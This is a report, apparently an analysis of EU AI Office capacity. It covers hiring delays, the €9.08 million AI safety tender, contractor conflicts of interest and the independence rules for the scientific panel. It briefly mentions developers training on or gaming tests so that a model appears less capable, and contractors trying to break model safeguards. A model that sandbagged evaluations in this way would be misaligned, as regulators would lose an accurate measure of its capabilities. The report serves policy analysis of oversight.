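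The search for the adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, objected in 2024 in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to attract good researchers to the rest of the office. The Commission opened the search to outsiders after finding nobody suitable inside the institutions, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*.

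The AI Office's lead scientific advisor post was at grade AD13, and external candidates had until 13 December 2024 to apply (RegImpact, *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI*, 2024). The current basic salary at that grade is between €16,500 and €18,700 a month, or about €200,000 to €225,000 a year. Five months after the deadline, the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but had not chosen anyone (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, 2025). The post was still empty in December 2025.

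The Commission eventually chose Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* places the appointment at the start of enforcement, so the office spent about two years without an adviser. Abate works on verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended, and on controlling systems that involve chance. This is a good background for judging what a test can prove about a model, but it differs from experience of training frontier models. The Commission still listed him as a member of the scientific panel after the panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026.

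### Why hiring has been slow

Low pay is the most common explanation, but it fits the departures to the UK institute better than the vacancies. The office hired 27 technology specialists at these salaries, including one from Google, so some good candidates accept them, perhaps because they want to work on enforcement. The adviser's post paid about three times as much as a typical specialist's and attracted dozens of applicants, yet it stayed empty for well over a year after the deadline. Pay probably affects who applies and how long they stay more than how long the Commission takes to choose.

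The hiring procedure explains the delays better. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited for an answer. This is plausible given the AI Office's own calls, under which an applicant can hear nothing for months and then has to take a multiple-choice test before getting a one-year contract. In the adviser's case, searching internally first added to the delay, but choosing from the outside candidates also took a long time, and the sources do not fully explain why. The UK institute's founders deliberately kept it free of much of the civil service's bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, says this let it work like a startup.

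Nationality rules reduce the choice of candidates. The UK institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, while the AI Office's calls for contract agents require EU citizenship. The Commission told Kroet that EU rules allow the institutions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, but using this exception can be politically difficult. In 2023, the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after criticism from President Emmanuel Macron of France and others. The Commission said it preferred a European for the adviser's post.

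Secondment may be another way around the citizenship rule. The European Commission's (2025) form for a seconded expert in the office's innovation and policy coordination unit has boxes for opening a post to Norway, Switzerland and other countries outside the EU. The Commission could borrow evaluators from a friendly government this way, although it might hesitate to give another state's employees access to a company's model weights.

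Some people also blame pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities. Baneth thought this was an unwritten political wish more than a rule, and the vacancy notices support his view. In the 2025 notice for a team leader, the Commission encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserved no posts for any nationality. Managers may still feel the pressure when choosing between two good candidates, and public documents would not show it.

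Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, argued that there are few European AI experts, and that many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. The record supports this only in part. Brauner, Grosse-Holz and Abate all came from institutions in Britain, so the Commission can attract Europeans who have left the EU. But the office has to recruit most of its evaluators from a small group of people with good alternatives, and each month of delay makes them more likely to take another job. Slow hiring therefore harms the AI Office more than it would a department hiring economists, who are much easier to find in Brussels.

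In the parliamentary reply that Agence Europe reported, Virkkunen cited her staff figures to defend the EU's technical capacity. Her answer is partly fair, because the Commission has built a technical team from almost nothing in two years, but it does not address the speed of recruitment or how many of these people have worked on frontier models. The Commission's practical response is the 2026 call, which covers a wider range of technical profiles and has looser degree requirements. The pay scale, citizenship rule, EPSO test and initial one-year contract have not changed since 2024.

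## Work bought from contractors and borrowed from other EU bodies

The Commission also pays outside organisations for technical work that its own staff lack the time or training to do. In the summer of 2025, a year before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, it invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million to help it assess systemic risks. The contracts announced so far last about three years, so the tender comes to roughly €3 million a year. The Commission budgets about €101,000 for each external employee in 2027, so €3 million would pay for about 30 people, about three-quarters of the AI safety unit's current size.

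### Who counts as a contractor

A contractor is an outside organisation that the Commission pays under a public procurement contract. Companies, nonprofits and universities can all bid. The winner picks and pays the people who do the work, and delivers an agreed product or service to the Commission, such as a test, a report or a series of workshops. A manager at the AI Office can reject a poor report but cannot reassign its author to a more urgent case.

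Contract agents, unlike contractors, are Commission staff. The Commission hires them under Article 3b of the EU's rules for non-permanent staff, which covers auxiliary tasks (European Commission, 2026). Each new contract agent therefore adds one to the AI Office's headcount, whereas an outside contract adds no staff, even if six organisations work on it.

Under Article 92(2) of the AI Act, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They may come from the scientific panel or elsewhere, but all must meet the panel's criteria, including independence from providers. In its call for panel members, the European Commission (2025) specified that it would appoint individuals "in a personal capacity", so a professor's university has no part in the appointment. By contrast, a contractor's organisation signs the contract and can usually replace an employee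 who leaves.

The same person can move from one role to another. Suppose a biologist, acting only as a contractor's employee, writes test questions that the AI Office's engineers put to a model. If the Commission then opens an evaluation under Article 92 and wants the biologist to probe the model directly, with the access that a provider must grant, it would probably have to appoint the biologist as an independent expert. The biologist would then need to show independence from providers and pass an information security check. Someone whose employer also sells services to the provider might be able to write the test but not carry out the evaluation.

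The AI Office can also get help without a tender from the Joint Research Centre and the cybersecurity agency ENISA. Neither has commercial clients.

| Person | Employer | What the AI Office can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Contract agent | The Commission | Any suitable task in the unit |
| Contractor's employee | The organisation that won the contract, or its subcontractor | The services agreed in the contract |
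| Independent expert under Article 92(2) | Usually a university or other outside body | Evaluation of a model |
| Joint Research Centre scientist | The Commission, in another department | Work agreed between the two departments |
| ENISA specialist | ENISA | Support within the agency's own remit |

### The tender for AI safety assistance

The European Commission's procurement notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, bases the tender on the AI Office's powers to monitor compliance (Article 89), evaluate models and require corrective measures. Contractors can therefore contribute evidence at every stage up to the withdrawal of a model, but only the Commission can decide to act on it. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme,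 so contractors and contract agents compete for the same funds.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's total at €9,080,000, divided into six lots that organisations can bid for separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by a consultant at the procurement firm Tendery.ai, lists the value of each lot, and the six values add up to that total.

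Five of the lots each deal with one kind of systemic risk and cover much the same work:

- workshops with the AI Office to model the risk;
- new tests that stay private to the Commission;
- existing public tests, fitted into the same framework;
- a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments;
- complex evaluations on demand;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and ways of reducing risk.

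The sixth lot covers a system for testing AI agents, including software, cloud computing support and a method for running complex benchmarks. Since the other five lots may all produce tests that involve agents, a delay or design fault in this system could hold up work on several risks.

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It announced the award on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise in CBRN threats and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI will also try to break models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot.

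Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination or threats to free speech on a large scale. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Announced suppliers |
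|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, leading a consortium |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with collaborators |
| 6 | System for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | |

The Tendery.ai consultant had urged AI safety organisations to bid, complaining that such contracts usually went to the same consultancies, which knew the paperwork but little about AI. Specialists won Lot 1. Technopolis is closer to the consultancies described in that complaint, though it brought in collaborators with technical knowledge. These two awards cover only a third of the tender's value, so they don't establish a pattern for the whole tender.

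The number of organisations in a consortium can exaggerate its capacity. Lot 1 is worth about €600,000 a year, which would pay for six contract agents. Divided equally among its six organisations, the money would cover roughly one employee in each, before paying for travel, computing and test participants. The AI Office is buying parts of many specialists' time, which is useful if it needs a nuclear expert for three weeks and a virologist for three months, but much less so if it suddenly needs a large team to test a new model.

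### From specification to biological test

The Commission is paying the Lot 1 consortium to help assess how much easier a given model would make it to cause mass harm with CBRN weapons. The work starts with workshops where contractors and AI Office staff build a risk model, which sets out step by step how an attack could happen and where it would be likely to fail. They then use the risk model to define scenarios to examine and thresholds for concern.

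In one scenario, a person with some training in biology repeatedly fails at laboratory work because nobody is there to explain what went wrong. If good advice would often turn those failures into successes, the AI Office needs to measure how well a model can diagnose laboratory problems. The threshold would be the level of model skill at which the estimated chance of an attack rises by an unacceptable amount.

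The next job is to find or write a test of that skill. SecureBio (2026) will supply ready-made tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. It will also write new tests for threats that existing ones do not cover. The ready-made tests should reach the AI Office sooner, but companies already know some of them. OpenAI has used the virology questions to assess its own models. A private test gives better protection against a company that trains its model on the questions or studies them to make the model appear less capable than it is.

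SecureBio will also compare models with human experts. A model's score of 45% on a set of questions is hard to interpret until people with relevant training have tried the same questions. If they average 25%, a novice might get better advice from the model than from most specialists, but if they average 80%, the model may still be a poor guide. This work takes up much of the budget because people with the necessary expertise are scarce and need hours to complete the test.

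A question set is usable only once engineers have built software to send the questions to a model, record the answers and score them. SecureBio will build some of this infrastructure, and Equistamp contributes evaluation engineering. The consortium will also shape a standard reporting procedure for CBRN risks. A good procedure would hold the Commission's own tests to the standards a critical reader applies to a company's safety report, for example by fixing the number of attempts per question. Such details could matter as much as the questions in a dispute over a fine.

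When a written test is not enough, the consortium can run an uplift study, in which researchers give one group of people access to a model, limit a second group to ordinary sources, and compare how well each group performs a task. This comes closer to measuring the model's effect, because a chatbot that answers examination questions well may still give advice that a beginner cannot follow. But a study with enough participants to detect a moderate difference is slow and expensive, so the AI Office can probably afford few of them with its €1.8 million.

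The thresholds are the most delicate part of the contract because the consortium is helping to define when a test result is serious enough for the Commission to request mitigation. A contractor can estimate how much a higher score would raise the chance of an attack, but deciding how much extra danger the public should accept is political, and the Commission has to defend that decision before the Court of Justice. Joint workshops give Commission staff a say in the thresholds, but a few officials may find it hard to challenge a number proposed by specialists from six organisations.

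FAR.AI announced the award exactly six months before the enforcement powers took effect. That was probably enough time to connect an existing test to the Commission's systems, but hardly enough to finish a risk model, write new questions and try them on human experts. So in the first months of enforcement, the AI Office probably had to rely more on ready-made biological tests than the specification suggests.

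### The consultancies behind the code of practice

Before this tender, the Commission hired contractors to support the drafting of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission in September 2024 wrote the code, with feedback from plenary sessions and workshops. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that the support contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Technopolis says it also supported the AI Office in preparing the code. It may have done so as a subcontractor or under a different contract.

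Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone said in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to bring Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, into French companies, and in 2024 it won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The campaign groups did not make the same accusation against the Centre for European Policy Studies.

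The groups based their legal argument on the Commission's tender specifications, which bar bidders from having conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". They had to show only that the interest could affect the work, not that a consultant had changed the code in Microsoft's favour. By that standard, Wavestone's partnership with Microsoft deserved close scrutiny, because Microsoft had a direct stake in rules for the models behind its products. The case against Intellera is weaker, since almost any large consultancy now sells AI services and Accenture's revenue does not depend on one provider. In both cases, the risk also depends on what the consultants did. A firm that books rooms and compiles attendance lists has little influence, while one that summarises hundreds of comments for the drafters can decide which objections they notice.

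The complaint followed wider criticism of the drafting process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accused large technology companies of using their influence to weaken the code, and quoted a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. This is evidence of outside pressure, which the Commission can resist if its own advisers are independent, but it does not show that the consultants passed the pressure on.

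The Commission denied that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others. This addressed the lobbying but not the consultants' business ties, which the two groups had raised at the end of April 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded to their criticism when they went to the Ombudsman in June.

The Ombudsman had criticised the Commission for a similar decision before. The complaint cites a 2020 case, probably the one described in Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. The Commission had hired a division of BlackRock, one of the world's largest investment companies, to study environmental and social rules for banks. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered the conflict of interest and called for clearer procurement guidelines.

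Another 2025 European Commission tender, *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095* for public chatbots about the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, requires bidders to declare that they have no conflicting interests. The AI safety tender probably has a similar condition. But bidders judge their own position when they sign such a declaration, and a consultancy may sincerely believe that a partnership with Microsoft is irrelevant to advice on the AI Act. If bidders had to list all paid work for model providers over the past few years, officials could make that judgement themselves.

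### Who wrote the study on risk responsibility

Expert work on the code continues now that the Commission supervises its signatories. On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, its study of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

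The study interprets these duties through their wording, legal context and purpose. It then compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. An AI Office lawyer could use the checklist to spot a company where the same manager is responsible for both launching a model and checking its risks. The Office would still need a technical specialist to judge whether the person responsible for assurance understands the model.

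The EU's Publications Office lists only DG CNECT, the AI Office's parent department, as the study's author. The Commission also publishes commissioned research under its departments' names, so either AI Office staff or a contractor may have written the study. Companies may treat the checklist as a guide to what the regulator expects, so a contractor that wrote it while also advising companies on compliance could profit from its own interpretation of the code. Naming the authors and any contract would let readers check for this conflict.

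### Help from the Joint Research Centre and ENISA

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, has done some of the scientific groundwork for the rules. Working closely with the AI Office, it produced six reports on assessing general-purpose models, covering computing power, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risks. The Commission says this work informed its guidelines on which providers fall under the rules. Such definitions need people who can study a question for months without having to respond to individual companies, which suits a research service better than an enforcement unit with deadlines.

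The two bodies also publish research together. According to the European Commission, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in 2026, has nine authors from the AI Office and two from the Joint Research Centre. The paper grew out of a workshop that the AI Office organised in April 2025. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, two of the safety unit's early hires, are among the authors. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is not Commission policy, but it is good evidence that the AI Office employs people who can engage with research on evaluations.

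Borrowing scientists from the Joint Research Centre avoids the commercial ties that caused problems with the code of practice, and the Commission keeps the scientists when a project ends. But the centre serves the whole Commission, so the AI Office has to compete with other departments for its time. The centre's scientists also work under the same staff rules as the AI Office, so low pay and slow recruitment can limit both.

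ENISA offers more specialised help because it knows how attackers break into networks. This is useful for judging whether a provider protects its model weights and whether a model could help criminals find software weaknesses. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered the agency access to its Mythos model in 2026. But ENISA's analysts, like some of the cybersecurity specialists in the AI safety unit, may never have run a full model evaluation.

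### Buying compared with hiring

Contractors were somewhat quicker to obtain than staff. Technopolis held its opening meeting in January 2026, about five months after the deadline for bids, while recruitment from the 2024 call for technology specialists was still under way after more than eight months. A contract also brings in a complete team at once, and the on-demand part of the AI safety tender lets the office order an evaluation without running another competition. But if the office needs something outside the six lots, it has to write a new specification and wait for bids.

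Rare skills are a better reason to use contractors. No regulator of this size would employ full-time specialists in every chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat, and contractors can divide such people's time between several customers. Other governments buy from the same small group. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK government hired SaferAI to review the risk methods of its AI Security Institute without an open call, citing a lack of competition "for technical reasons" on its procurement service, Find a Tender. Buyers have to justify skipping a competition, so this explanation is not neutral evidence that suppliers are scarce. But the repeated use of the same suppliers supports the view that few organisations can do this work. Several governments could also miss the same risks if they all rely on one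 supplier's tests.

Contracting work out also avoids the citizenship rule for contract agents. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American and GovAI is British, so the Lot 1 consortium can draw on people whom the AI Office could not hire through its own calls. According to a comment under the Tendery.ai post, the rules limit which countries' organisations can bid but do not restrict subcontractors by country. The commenter was quoting an AI-generated summary, which is weak evidence for a legal rule, but the consortium's membership shows that organisations from outside the EU can take part. The drawback for an enforcement authority is that contractors living and working in another country's jurisdiction may see detailed attack scenarios and, if the Commission appoints them to an evaluation, the inner workings of a company's model.

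The Lot 1 consortium has a different kind of conflict of interest from the one in the code of practice. Its members include nonprofits founded to reduce AI risks, which have less obvious reason than a commercial consultancy to please Microsoft or OpenAI. But a provider facing a fine could argue that they are inclined to see danger. SaferAI publishes ratings of AI companies' risk management, so it has already taken a public position on firms that the AI Office may investigate. As a paid supplier, it also has a financial interest in the debate about the office's size. Chloé Touzet, who drew attention to how few people work in enforcement, works for SaferAI. Her point may still be correct, but readers should know about the contract. The best protection against both kinds of bias is for AI Office staff to check the methods and repeat important tests themselves.

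That protection depends on having enough capable staff, so buying cannot replace hiring. An office without its own evaluators could not write a good specification, notice that a contractor had tested the wrong version of a model or explain the result in court. The people who wrote the *Science* paper could do much of this, but they are few, and every lot needs somebody to attend its workshops and check its deliverables. With six lots and an AI safety unit of about 40 people, supervising contractors could use up a noticeable share of the time the contracts were supposed to save.

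The Commission has tried to keep some of the knowledge it pays for. The new tests will remain private to it, and a written procedure should let its engineers run them after the contractors leave. Under the Commission's standard service contracts, the EU owns what a contractor creates for it, while the contractor generally keeps its rights to earlier material. The EU should therefore own the custom biological tests, but the AI Office may need a new licence to keep using SecureBio's existing ones.

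Even a test the Commission owns becomes less useful as models improve. Once every leading model scores close to the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous advance from an ordinary one, and somebody has to write harder questions and recruit human experts to try them. The people who know best how to do this will mostly work for the contractors. The sociotechnical contract ends in December 2028 and the CBRN contract around the start of 2029. If the next tender takes as long as the last, the Commission will have to invite bids by mid-2028 to avoid a gap between contracts.

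## Who sits on the scientific panel and what makes them independent

The AI Office's contractors can also have AI companies as customers. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts so that the Office can get advice from people who do not depend on those companies. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers took effect. Members cannot delegate their work, so a professor may not send a doctoral student instead.

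Article 68 of the Act requires members to have expertise in AI, to be independent of providers and to work carefully and objectively. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which needed the member states' approval, sets out the detailed rules.

### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The regulation limits the panel to 60 members. The Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, and it chose the maximum for the first term. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the 27 EU member states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each of these 30 countries.

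At least four-fifths of the 60 seats, or 48, must go to nationals of the 30 countries, which leaves at most 12 for people from elsewhere. If each country gets one seat, at least 18 more must go to second or third nationals. A country loses its guaranteed seat if no applicant meets the criteria, or if the guarantee would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The four-fifths rule has no such exceptions.

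| | Rule for 60 seats | Panel appointed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA countries with a member | 30, if suitable candidates apply | 29 |
| Nationals of those countries | At least 48 | 49 |
| Nationals of other countries | At most 12 | 11 |
| Members from any one EU or EEA country | At most 3 | 3 |

The 2026 figures are a count of the names on the European Commission's published list. Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without a member. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each, six countries have two, and the other 16 have one. The members from outside the EEA are two Canadians, two Britons, two Americans, and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

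Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but, unlike the other members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, it is not in the EEA, so the panel's Swiss member takes one of the 12 open seats. The European Commission's announcement of the call for members, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), wrongly counted all EFTA countries towards the 80%, but the panel would meet the limits either way.

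The rules classify experts by nationality, not by where they work. The University of Cambridge lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo as academics at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but they fill Irish, Italian and Spanish places. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin count as nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China, although the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a German research institute, announced their selection as its own news. The Commission can therefore appoint Europeans who have moved abroad, but it may have to turn away a foreigner who has worked in Germany for years.

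Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the MEP Axel Voss, criticised the national quotas while the Commission was still choosing members. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) wrote that governments had pressed for the quotas and could do so because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have somebody ready to advise on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use the exception, though both countries eventually got a member.

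The quotas probably did less harm than he feared. Sixteen countries have a single member, so even if all 16 of those members were weaker than the best rejected applicants, the rule would have affected only about a quarter of the panel. The upper limit may matter as much, because a fourth German or French candidate could not join, however good, while the Commission left one of the 12 open seats unused.

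### From the call to the appointments

The Commission opened the call on 16 June 2025 and closed it on 14 September. Hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact in research on AI or its effects. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), they also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

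- evaluating what models can do and tend to do;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical measures to reduce risk, such as filters and safety training;
- risks from misuse and deployment, including biological weapons, manipulation and discrimination;
- the use of models for cyberattacks;
- providers' own cybersecurity;
- risks that emerge from a model's behaviour, such as deception or self-replication;
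- measuring the computation used in training.

These areas closely match the AI Office's work, but members needed expertise in only one of them, so a member may not be able to run a model evaluation.

Applicants could include a statement from a public authority in their country attesting to their expertise. This gave governments a way to support candidates, and Zenner warned the Commission not to trust government recommendations blindly. When two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission had to prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

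The European Commission announced the result on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), eight and a half months after the deadline. The process took about as long as the office's recruitment of contract agents, although panel members did not have to negotiate a salary or move to Brussels. The Commission put qualified applicants it did not select on a reserve list, from which it can replace members who leave. The first term lasts until mid-2028, and the Commission can renew members' appointments.

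The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian, as vice-chair. Both posts last for the panel's term and are renewable once. The Commission consults the chair before assigning members to a task, which gives the chair some influence over who does the work.

### Fields and employers

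According to the Commission, most members work in universities, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The best known is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, says ten of its affiliates are on the panel, about a sixth of the total.

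Other members work outside machine learning or outside universities. Michèle Finck does legal research on AI. The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) announced both her appointment and the institute's seat on the Advisory Forum, a separate body through which companies and other interested groups advise the Commission. Finck sits on the panel as an individual, while the institute chose a colleague to represent it on the forum. Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians on the panel, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS, 2026).

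Five of the panel's 60 members, including the chair, have a connection to the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, which reflects how small the field is. Three are academics there now, and two, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to it. These connections are not a conflict of interest under the rules, which concern ties to companies, but they could narrow the range of views, since people who have worked together often share assumptions about which risks matter.

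### The independence test

By November 2026, the scientific panel had contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A member who depended on either company for income would have had a reason to soften those questions.

Article 10 of the implementing regulation requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. During their term, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

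Without the last condition, the rule would exclude much of the academic world, because the rest of the test is so broad. Anybody who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. A university that develops an AI tool and releases it under its own name can be a provider under the Act, even if the tool is free, which would make its professors employees of a provider. The condition means that someone has to judge whether a particular job or contract could influence a member's advice.

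The Commission's 2025 call was stricter than the regulation. It required applicants to have no employment or contract with a provider, both when they applied and throughout the term. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who subscribes to a provider's chatbot. It would probably also exclude many former employees of AI companies, who often remain bound by a confidentiality agreement. Under the regulation, such an agreement matters only if it could affect their independence, for instance by preventing them from criticising the company. The regulation is the binding law, and its wording is more workable.

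Neither version covers past employment or contracts, so a researcher could leave an AI company in May and join the panel in June, as long as no employment or relevant contract continued. The regulation also does not stop members from joining a provider when their term ends, although a member negotiating for such a job has an obvious interest to declare.

Article 68(4), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, forbids members to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, when they carry out the panel's tasks. Alessandro Abate is both a panel member and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. This does not breach the rule on independence from providers, but it makes his freedom from instructions harder to guarantee, because he works for the office that the panel advises.

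### Declarations, confidentiality and dismissal

The contract rule excludes only the plainest conflicts. For everything else, the Commission relies on a declaration of interests, which every applicant had to complete. It covers the following:

| Subject | What a member must declare |
|---|---|
| Work | Jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts in the past five years with organisations that have an interest in the panel's field |
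| Governance | Part in the decisions of such organisations, or a vote on their scientific advisory bodies, in the past five years |
| Research support | Grants, sponsorship and non-monetary help in the past five years, to the member or the member's research entity |
| Investments | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or carrying at least 5% of its votes |
| Intellectual property | Patents and other rights that the panel's work might affect |
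| Public positions | Expert opinions given for an organisation, and posts in which the member defended a view in the field |
| Family | Relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents |
| Anything else | Other facts that could appear to undermine independence |

The Commission treats a declared interest as a conflict only if it may compromise a member's capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or if people may reasonably perceive it as doing so. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, leaving the drafting of an opinion to others or abstaining from a vote.

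Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, and the Commission reconsiders conflicts each time it assigns a task. The AI Office also checked applicants' public information, such as their publications. Its AI safety unit was responsible for the applicants' data, so the unit that most needs the panel's help was also involved in selecting its members. The unit has good reason to choose competent people, but also an incentive to be lenient about the ties of an expert it badly wants.

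Each member also signs a declaration of confidentiality. Members may see documents that providers keep from competitors, and EU law requires them to protect professional secrets even after they leave the panel.

The Commission may dismiss a member who breaches confidentiality or no longer meets the independence requirements. The call also allows dismissal of a member who can no longer contribute effectively. Dismissal is optional in each case, so the Commission could instead let a member stay after ending a contract that compromised their independence. The Commission also decides on renewals, which gives it some power over members who have broken no rule but whose advice it dislikes.

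### Funded professors and paid evaluators

An AI company might give a university €500,000 for research on testing models, and the money might pay two doctoral students supervised by a professor on the panel. The company's contract is with the university, so the professor has no job or contract with a provider and passes the test in Article 10. The professor must still declare the grant. The Commission would have good reason to exclude the professor from any task concerning that company, because the students' salaries depend on the company's goodwill.

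If the same company had paid for a new chemistry building, the professor might still have to declare it, because the "research entity" on the form could mean the laboratory, the department or the whole university. Under the widest reading, almost every member from a large university would have something to declare, so the number of declared interests is a poor measure of a company's influence.

Indirect funding is harder to trace. Ahmed (September 2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The same situation could arise on the EU's panel. A member must declare a grant from a foundation with an interest in AI, but the form has no field for the foundation's own investments, so a reader would have to look those up separately.

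An evaluator whose employer sells tests to AI companies is a harder case. The evaluator knows how to run the evaluations that the AI Office needs to judge, and works for the testing firm rather than a provider. But the firm's income, and perhaps the evaluator's job, depends on customers whose models the panel may discuss. A freelancer paid by the same customers for the same work would probably fail the independence test, because the freelancer would have a personal contract with the provider.

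The AI Office takes a broader view of independence when providers hire outside evaluators. In July 2026 it discussed a proposed scoring system with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". By that standard, a firm that earned half its revenue from one company would struggle to appear independent of it. The Commission could reasonably use the same approach when it assigns panel members to tasks.

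Even if the evaluator took no part in cases about the firm's customers, a conflict of interest would remain, because the firm could profit if the panel recommended the firm's testing method or more outside testing in general. The evaluator could give evidence on such questions while another member drafted the advice.

### Shareholders and advocates

Owning shares is not employment, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a contractual relationship. A member could therefore hold €50,000 of shares in a provider and pass the basic test, but would have to declare them. If a member held €9,000 of shares in each of four AI companies, each holding would fall below the declaration threshold, even though the total would be €36,000. The general question about other relevant facts should cover such a portfolio, though it leaves more to the member's judgement.

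Former employees may have much larger holdings. Companies often pay their researchers partly in shares or options, which can be hard to sell while the company is private. An option is a contract with the company, so an outstanding one probably falls under Article 10. Its value also depends on the company's performance, which a decision to restrict a model could hurt. Selling the shares and giving up the options would solve the problem, but few people would do so for part-time advisory work.

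An advocate who publicly defended a view on AI risk while holding a post, such as head of a campaign to pause AI development, must declare it even if they have no financial tie to any provider. The same would apply to someone who argued, as a representative of an industry association, that fears about loss of control were exaggerated.

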